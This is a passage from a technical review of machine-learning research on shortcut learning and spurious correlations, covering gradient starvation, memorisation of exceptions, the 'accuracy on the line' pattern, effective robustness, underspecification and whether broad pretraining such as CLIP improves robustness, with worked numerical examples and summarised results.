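The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers +1 if the total is positive. Its margin on an example, m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), is positive when the answer is right. Training minimises the average of ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a standard loss called logistic loss. At each step, the push on a weight is the average over all examples of

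y × feature × 1/(1 + eᵐ)

The last factor is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, so an example it already gets right with confidence has almost no effect.

Both weights start at zero, where this factor is 1/2 for every example. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 1. The first step moves the core weight by 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and the spurious weight by 1/2 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. The table shows what happens as training continues:

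| Steps taken | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin on majority | Margin on exceptions | Next push on core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 | 0.07 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

After one training step, the model gets every exception wrong. The size of the gradient on the core weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06, although the core feature is as reliable as before. Majority examples contributed 0.475 to the first gradient but only 0.01 to the second, because the spurious feature already accounts for them.

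*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simplified neural network. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ reflect the strength of the spurious and core features and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the answer. If the spurious feature is strong enough, the network can therefore learn it faster at first even when it is less reliable than the core feature.

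*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation (the gradient determines how training adjusts each weight). It described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strengths. They proved, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

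Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest experiment used two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could fit between them. The network now used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

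Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the mechanism by disrupting it with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident on easy examples that they no longer contribute to learning. On the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. On handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the answer in training but usually contradicted it at test time, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%.

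The digit result is weaker evidence than it looks, because colour was the better predictor in training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour matched 80% or 90% depending on the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the test set to choose the strength of the penalty. The CelebA result is closer to the Waterbirds puzzle, because hair colour is visible in the photo and gender is only a proxy for it.

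### Exceptions can correct the error, but slowly

In the two-weight model, the shortcut doesn't last. After the first step, the exceptions account for most of the gradient on the core weight and also push the spurious weight back down. Training accuracy stays at 95% from step 1 to step 22, then rises to 100% at step 23, when the model starts getting the exceptions right. A developer watching only accuracy might think that learning had finished before then and stop early.

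After step 23, the spurious weight settles near 0.49 and never returns to zero. The core weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly, reaching about 6 after 1,000 steps and 13 after a million. The spurious feature therefore contributes about a quarter as much as the core feature after 1,000 steps, and about a ninth as much after a million. After 1,000 steps, a spurious feature more than about four times its training size would outweigh the core feature and could make the model fail.

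Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which the core feature is always right and simple to use but the spurious feature is sometimes wrong, because the usual explanations do not cover such tasks. They proved that the spurious feature's relative influence shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. The network learns the correlation early in training, when every example still has a large effect. The later updates that counteract it are much smaller.

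To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that agreed with the answer and one with a cue that disagreed. They repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. This added no new pictures, so it could not make the core feature harder to learn. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still depended more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, on both handwritten digits and small photos.

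If the training data contain no exceptions, more training does not help even the two-weight model. Every step raises the spurious weight three times as much as the core weight, so the ratio between them never changes. A cow on sand will have a negative margin however long training lasts.

### Large networks can memorise the exceptions

Training examples that contradict the shortcut correct the network only while it gets them wrong. A large network can learn to fit each one using details that no other example shares, such as a smudge in the corner of one photo. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to his Earth-centred astronomy to account for planets that seemed to move backwards. These extra circles fixed the model's predictions but kept its mistaken assumption that the planets orbit the Earth.

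Bayat and colleagues showed the effect with an easily learned spurious feature that agreed with the answer in 90% of training examples. Without random details specific to each example, the model first learned the spurious feature and then switched to the core feature, as the two-weight model does. With those details added, the model used them to fit the exceptions and kept the shortcut. No training errors remained to push it toward the core feature, and it failed on new exceptions. Bayat and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear models.

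An extension of the two-weight model shows why memorising can be easier. Suppose there are 100 training examples, five of them exceptions, and each example has a private feature that equals 10 in that example and 0 in all the others. Many sets of weights fit all the examples. With logistic loss, long training moves the weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

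- Using only the core feature takes a core weight of 1, so the sum is 1.
- Using the spurious feature takes a weight of 1/3, plus a private weight of size 0.2 for each of the five exceptions. The sum is 1/9 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.31.

The solution with the smallest sum is a mixture, with core and spurious weights both about 0.21. A new exception has no trained private weight, so its margin is 0.21 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.42, and the model gets it wrong. If the private features equalled 1 instead of 10, memorising would need much larger weights, and the solution would have a core weight of 0.95 and a spurious weight of only 0.01. A model's capacity to memorise can therefore determine whether it relies on the shortcut.

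In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by varying the size of real models. An overparameterised model has more than enough weights to fit every training example. Models of every size did badly on the worst group with plain ERM, so Sagawa and colleagues gave examples from rare groups more weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

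| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. The extra weight on rare groups worked for small models because they could not fit the exceptions while using the shortcut. Large models could memorise the exceptions, which left little training error for the extra weight to amplify.

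In simulated data, larger models did better on the worst group when Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups or removed the spurious feature, so size alone is not the problem. They also trained large networks on CelebA after discarding majority examples until all the groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. Worst-group error fell to 15.1%, and average error was about the same as for the small network trained on all the data. Discarding data helped because the shortcut no longer fit most of the examples, so using it would have required memorising many more of them.

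Sagawa and colleagues' explanation for why networks learn the shortcut assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A model using the core feature then has to memorise some examples from every group, while a model using the shortcut has to memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a large model can prefer the shortcut even when the core feature is never wrong. They found that fitting more images required larger weights, for both handwritten digits and small photos, perhaps because a larger collection contains more difficult cases. A model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background to classify the majority and shape only for the few exceptions.

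They expressed this as a ratio r, the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions using the core feature, divided by the size needed to fit every example that way. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin solution is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious feature lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. When r is 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

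### Training choices change the result

The amount of data affects which feature is worth learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, which includes both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than a background rule and is never wrong. If the background rule is wrong 5% of the time, recording its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example. The shape rule then gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples.

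Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark. More data can therefore remove a simple shortcut. But it can also do harm if the unreliable cue is the complex one, because that cue might never have been worth learning with a small dataset.

The learning rate matters too. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of image network at a range of learning rates, mostly until the networks fitted all their training examples. Higher rates improved accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation, until the rate was so high that training became unstable. The datasets included coloured digits and digits paired with photos, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds followed the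 same pattern.

On coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues found that results at the best and worst learning rates differed by about 4 percentage points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for an 18-layer image network and 31 for a 50-layer one. The larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, so comparing model sizes at a single learning rate could be misleading.

Barsbey and colleagues think large steps help by making the network confidently wrong about the exceptions. In the two-weight model, the exceptions are 5% of the examples but account for about 95% of the loss after a large first step. After a step one-tenth as large, they would account for about 9%. Large steps can therefore act like extra weight on the exceptions, without anyone having to label them. Across several datasets, the networks in which exceptions reached the highest share of the loss were also the most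 accurate on data without the correlation. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, and Barsbey and colleagues say they do not yet have a full account.

The 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues seems to contradict Barsbey and colleagues, since it associates large learning rates with simple patterns shared across examples, and small rates with complex patterns and memorising. The two views are compatible if the core feature is the only pattern that the majority and the exceptions share. But without exceptions, the large errors that Barsbey and colleagues rely on would never arise.

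### The same preference helps networks generalise

Simplicity bias can also be useful. A large network can fit almost any set of answers, including random ones, so it needs some preference among the rules that fit. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a preference for simple functions is a large part of why networks work on new examples. Networks with a weaker preference made more errors on handwritten digits after training on 1,000 images, and even a modest weakening could greatly increase the errors. A strong preference helped less when the function to be learned was more complex.

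This is good evidence that the preference helps on some tasks, but the theory behind it is incomplete. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical proofs link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer explanations concern the simplicity of the single model that training finds. No proof yet connects that kind of simplicity to generalisation.

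The usual strength of networks' preference for simple functions is not always best. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adjusted this preference by learning new activation functions (the small non-linear steps inside a network) for each dataset. Networks that learned more complex functions did better on several kinds of task, including some with shortcuts. But the right adjustment differed between datasets, so a developer cannot simply make every network prefer complexity.

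*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a form of regression has a trade-off between avoiding the spurious feature and keeping error low on data from the training source. A developer who tunes a model only on such data may therefore select for the shortcut.

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest letting a network keep its preference for simple features but making it continue learning after it finds one that works. They discuss a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows, although the book also contains enough information to learn chess. The researchers see no harm in learning the arrows as long as the network learns chess too. But a network that has learned both would still need a way to choose between them when an arrow points to a bad move, and it cannot learn one from a book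 in which the arrows are always right.

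## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data. Across thousands of image models, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and the relation is approximately linear. This does not necessarily mean that the models avoid shortcuts. Relying on a shortcut should raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on unfamiliar data, but only if the shift breaks the correlation behind the shortcut, and many of the shifts in these studies may not do so.

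### The straight-line pattern

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models. They trained each on one dataset, measured its accuracy on held-out images from that dataset and on images from a different source, and plotted one accuracy against the other. This table shows some of the results. R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit.

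| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | New photos collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos of the same classes from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | New photos collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
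| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photos from camera traps | Photos from other camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The last row covers models trained from scratch. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line, with a tighter fit (R² = 0.881).

The CIFAR-10 models included old methods such as nearest neighbours as well as deep networks. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the training data moved it along the same line. The lines generally lay below the diagonal, so models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

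Taori, Dave and colleagues had already found this pattern with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The fit was almost perfect for new photos collected the same way as ImageNet's, and R² was 0.95 for photos of objects in varied scenes. R² fell to 0.83 for a set of video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly.

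The lines are straightest when researchers rescale the accuracies first. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only a fiftieth. Taori and colleagues used the log-odds of the accuracy p, ln(p/(1 − p)). Miller and colleagues used a similar scale called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

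Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shift divides every model's odds of being right by three:

| In-distribution accuracy | Odds of being right | Odds after the shift | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 | 33 | 97% |

These points form a curve on ordinary axes. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% before the shift adds 32 points after it, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 18. The points form a straight line on log-odds axes because dividing the odds by three always subtracts ln 3, or about 1.1, from the log-odds.

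Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why lines appear. Two classes of data form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier measures each example along a direction θ of length 1, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. The shift multiplies the centres by a and the spread by c, and also moves the centres a distance b in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy is

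Φ((a θ·μ + b θ·Δ) / (cσ))

In data with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. The probit of the new accuracy is then about a/c times the probit of the old one, and every classifier falls near the same line. This reasoning requires Δ to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If they all learned to rely on grass and the shift removes the grass, θ·Δ is far from zero and the prediction fails.

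### Effective robustness

A model can do well on unfamiliar data just because it is a better model in general. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the in-distribution accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its out-of-distribution accuracy, and β(acc₁) is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts. Taori and colleagues fit the line to models trained without any special method for improving robustness.

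They illustrate the problem with two models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on the familiar data to 75% on the new data, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. If the line is the one in the table of odds, it predicts 57% for the first and 75% for the second, so their effective robustness is 18 points and 1 point. A developer choosing between them for use on the new data should take the second, because it is slightly more accurate there despite its lower effective robustness.

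Effective robustness can rise even when a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data falls. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were an average of 6.7 points more accurate than the line predicts. But for one standard architecture, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the change in out-of-distribution accuracy when a method is applied to a model.

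Most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on unaltered photos from new sources. The main exception was training on much more data, which put three of the most accurate models between 1.1 and 2.1 points above the line. But more data did not reliably help, since another model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. In Miller and colleagues' tests, CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, was slightly above the CIFAR-10 line.

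### Why models that use shortcuts can still fit the line

A shortcut can raise accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. In the cow and camel example, the background rule scored 95% and the shape rule 92%. Suppose that several models each use the background for some share of the photos, chosen at random, and shape for the rest:

| Share of photos judged by background | Accuracy on familiar photos (95% match) | Accuracy at a new site (94% match) | Accuracy at a new site (50% match) |
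|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Half | 93.5% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 95% | 94% | 50% |

The models that rely most on the background do best on both sets of photos when 94% of the backgrounds match, but the ranking reverses when only 50% match.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't include shifts that make shortcuts harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed this relationship, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

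Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the risk with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network could learn to look for the tube. It could then do well at a new hospital but still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

However, models can form a line even when the shortcut no longer works. Suppose that all the models use the background for half the photos and differ only in how well they recognise shapes. Each ten-point improvement in shape recognition then adds five points to accuracy, both on familiar photos and on photos from the new site, where 50% of backgrounds match. The models form a perfect line, but each is 22.5 points less accurate at the new site. Their effective robustness is zero because the measure compares them only with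 one another. The relation can reverse only if some models rely on the shortcut more than others.

### Shifts that weaken or reverse the relation

Miller and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to out-of-distribution accuracy for some shifts. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which the unfamiliar slides come from another hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photos also gave a loose fit between the two accuracies, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the photos.

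Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

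These differences were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features from one another. These classifiers covered a wider range and showed more clearly that accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this downward trend. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph. Those classifiers formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital.

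They found some degree of reversal in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Stopping training when accuracy on familiar data peaked often did not give the best accuracy on unfamiliar data. By contrast, in Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, changing the training time only moved models along the line relating the two accuracies.

Wrong labels can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images whose labels were correlated with the region of the world. With clean labels, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images rose together, despite the spurious correlation. The researchers then corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among models that memorised all the corrupted labels, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Models that did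 not fit all the labels still showed a positive but weaker relation. Few real datasets have this many wrong labels, so the experiment is better evidence of how a reversal can happen than of how often it does.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about linear classifiers. To memorise a wrong label, a classifier has to use details that have nothing to do with the task. Let k be the number of irrelevant features it uses, with weights between τ and M in size. A shift pushes these features against the right answer by at least γ on average, with random variation σ, and C is the classifier's largest margin before the shift. If kτγ is at least C, the chance that the shift makes the classifier get a positive example wrong is at least

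1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

Suppose every weight is 0.1, γ and σ are 1, and C is 2. With 20 irrelevant features, the formula gives no useful lower bound on the chance of an error. With 25, the chance is at least 39%, and with 40, at least 99%. Each weight is small, but the shift pushes all the features in a harmful direction, so the effects add up.

More training data may not improve out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset with the same proportion of wrong labels has more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

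### Reversals that an average conceals

Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data can be positively related across a whole test set but negatively related on most of its examples. Suppose a new model is more accurate than an old one on familiar data. On 60% of the unfamiliar examples, accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, and on the other 40% it rises from 60% to 90%. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar data rises from 72% to about 82%, even though the new model is worse on most of the examples.

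Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases in existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each one got right. A program then looked for a large subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and the researchers checked the result on models that the search had not used. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

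| Unfamiliar test data | Examples | Share in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 75% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 50% |
| Wildlife photos from another camera trap | 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

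A search for the worst subset will tend to find something bad, so its results need to be compared with controls. In random subsets, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data still had a strong positive correlation. For the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that the search was not just collecting hard examples. The X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the check used different families of network.

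These controls don't fully rule out wrong labels as a cause of the reversals. A model that correctly reads a mislabeled X-ray is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such images even if they use no shortcut. The subsets are good evidence that averages can mislead, but weaker evidence that spurious correlations caused every reversal.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The vertical line in Teney and colleagues' plot is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently in use. The training data do not determine which of these models a developer gets, so small random choices can decide it.

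McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how large the differences can be. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, always starting from the same pretrained weights and using the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT varied. They then ran each model on HANS, the test in which shared words can mislead:

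| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New MultiNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS: same words, not entailed | 5% | 55% |
| Swapped subject and object (part of the row above) | 0% | 66.2% |

An example of the last type has "The doctor visited the lawyer" as its premise and "The lawyer visited the doctor" as its hypothesis. Some models accepted every such hypothesis, while others rejected up to two thirds of them. Yet on MultiNLI, pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Their MultiNLI scores differed by at most 1.2 points, so a developer could not have used those scores to pick out the better models.

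The other five main categories of HANS examples gave fairly consistent results, so the random choices mattered much more for some kinds of sentence than for others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the 100 models. In the loss landscape, where each point is a set of weights and its height is the loss, the models that handled the swapped words better lie in a separate valley from those that relied on word overlap.

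One training run is therefore weak evidence about an architecture. If one run of a new model scores 50% on these HANS examples and one run of BERT scores 10%, the difference could be due to luck.

### Applying these measures to language models

Researchers can use the same measures on a language model fine-tuned for one task, because they know which examples it learned from. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on BOSS, a benchmark with shifted versions of several language tasks, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be straight, bent or V-shaped, depending on the task, the size of the model and how long it trained. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also studied a language task, training 710 models, ranging from BERT to GPT-2, on online comments.

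For a model that works from a prompt, researchers can choose one version of a task as the familiar one and then change it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes results of this kind:

| Task | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Different language | 98% | 83% |
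| Completing a sentence with the right name | Reworded templates | 98% | 71% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Different symbols for the options | 65% | 60% |
| MMLU | Added distractor | 65% | 55% |

On another task, rewording lowered accuracy only from 97% to 92%. So an initial score of 97% or 98% is little help in predicting how far accuracy will fall after rewording. These results come from different tasks and changes, though, while the line describes many models tested on one task and one change. They do not show whether language models that score higher on the original wording also score higher on the new wording.

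Developers also want to predict accuracy on new data without labelling it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that how often two models agree, which can be measured without labels, can follow a line much like the one for accuracy. But *ODP Bench* (2025), which compares many methods for predicting out-of-distribution performance on images, found that most work well on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts.

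It is often unclear which data are familiar to a broadly pretrained model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without training them on the benchmarks. On the subsets where accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data had been negatively correlated for other models, the correlation was positive for these, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against treating this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to the vision-language models, or both may have been in their training data. Large language models present the same problem, since their developers rarely publish the full training text.

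## Does pretraining on broad data make a model more robust?

Pretraining on broad data usually makes a model more accurate on unfamiliar data. It gives much less protection against shortcuts in the examples a developer later uses to adapt the model, and the model can also learn shortcuts from the pretraining data itself. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. They are still useful because researchers could change one factor at a time, which is rarely possible with a current model.

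### Text models under shift

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen text models on seven datasets. The newer models were pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. Most of the older ones started from word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, and had to learn from the task's own examples how words combine. Each model was trained on text from one source, then tested on text from that source and another.

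This table shows four of the results, including those of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. The first two rows give the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the model's ratings of sentence similarity and the correct ratings. The other rows give accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

| Training text | Unfamiliar text | LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
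|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | Video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| News headlines | Sentences from news | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Reviews of American restaurants | Reviews of Japanese restaurants | 88.0 → 89.6 | 90.8 → 92.0 | 93.0 → 93.4 |

The transformers were also more accurate on familiar text, which could explain part of their advantage but not all of it. A convolutional network, another older type of model, nearly matched BERT on the long film reviews (91.0% against 91.8%) but fell further behind on the short ones (83.0% against 87.6%).

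The amount of pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation either. One set of word vectors was trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT was trained on about 3 billion. Larger versions of BERT did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, but RoBERTa, which was trained on a larger and more varied body of text, often lost less accuracy than BERT.

These results provide little evidence about whether models rely on shortcuts, because the shifts mostly changed topic and style. For example, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed when it was fine-tuned on telephone conversations and tested on letters. But crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the same way for both, so a model that associated "not" with contradiction could also have kept its accuracy.

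### CLIP on changed images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images to match each image to its own caption rather than to others. To classify a photo, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the phrase that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

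*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) tested CLIP on seven collections of images that differ from ImageNet's, including sketches, artworks and video frames. A standard network trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%.

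Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model never trained on ImageNet should not be able to exploit patterns found only there. They then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training photos. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. Average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the collection that most resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on artworks and by 2.8 on sketches.

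The new classifier may have learned ImageNet's shortcuts, but Radford and colleagues said they could not be confident of that. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) supports the suspicion with a more direct test, which compares accuracy on images with and without a class's usual spurious features. CLIP's effective robustness also dropped significantly on this test once it had a classifier fitted to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues also cautioned that zero-shot CLIP can still exploit any spurious correlation that its training data share with the test.

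### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from earlier image networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the phrases used for classification and the training objective. They ruled out the number of images because earlier studies had found that more data of the same kind does not change effective robustness.

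To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed photos with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photos came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on the photos with this text, using CLIP's approach, and another on the same photos with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had far less than CLIP. Starting the text-trained model from CLIP's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

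They also tried the reverse, keeping a broad set of photos and removing nearly all the language. They pretrained a network on about 15 million captioned Flickr photos, using only the images. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of photos whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

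Changing the phrases used for classification raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have the same effect. CLIP's training objective is contrastive, so it pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Other contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came from its more diverse training images. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use a broad collection without paying people to label it. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters most, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, since the Flickr collection differs from ImageNet in other ways. The model trained on captioned ImageNet photos was only 31.5% accurate, so the experiments could have missed a benefit of captions that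 appears only in more accurate models. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question of whether captions directly improve robustness.

### Learning from a few exceptions

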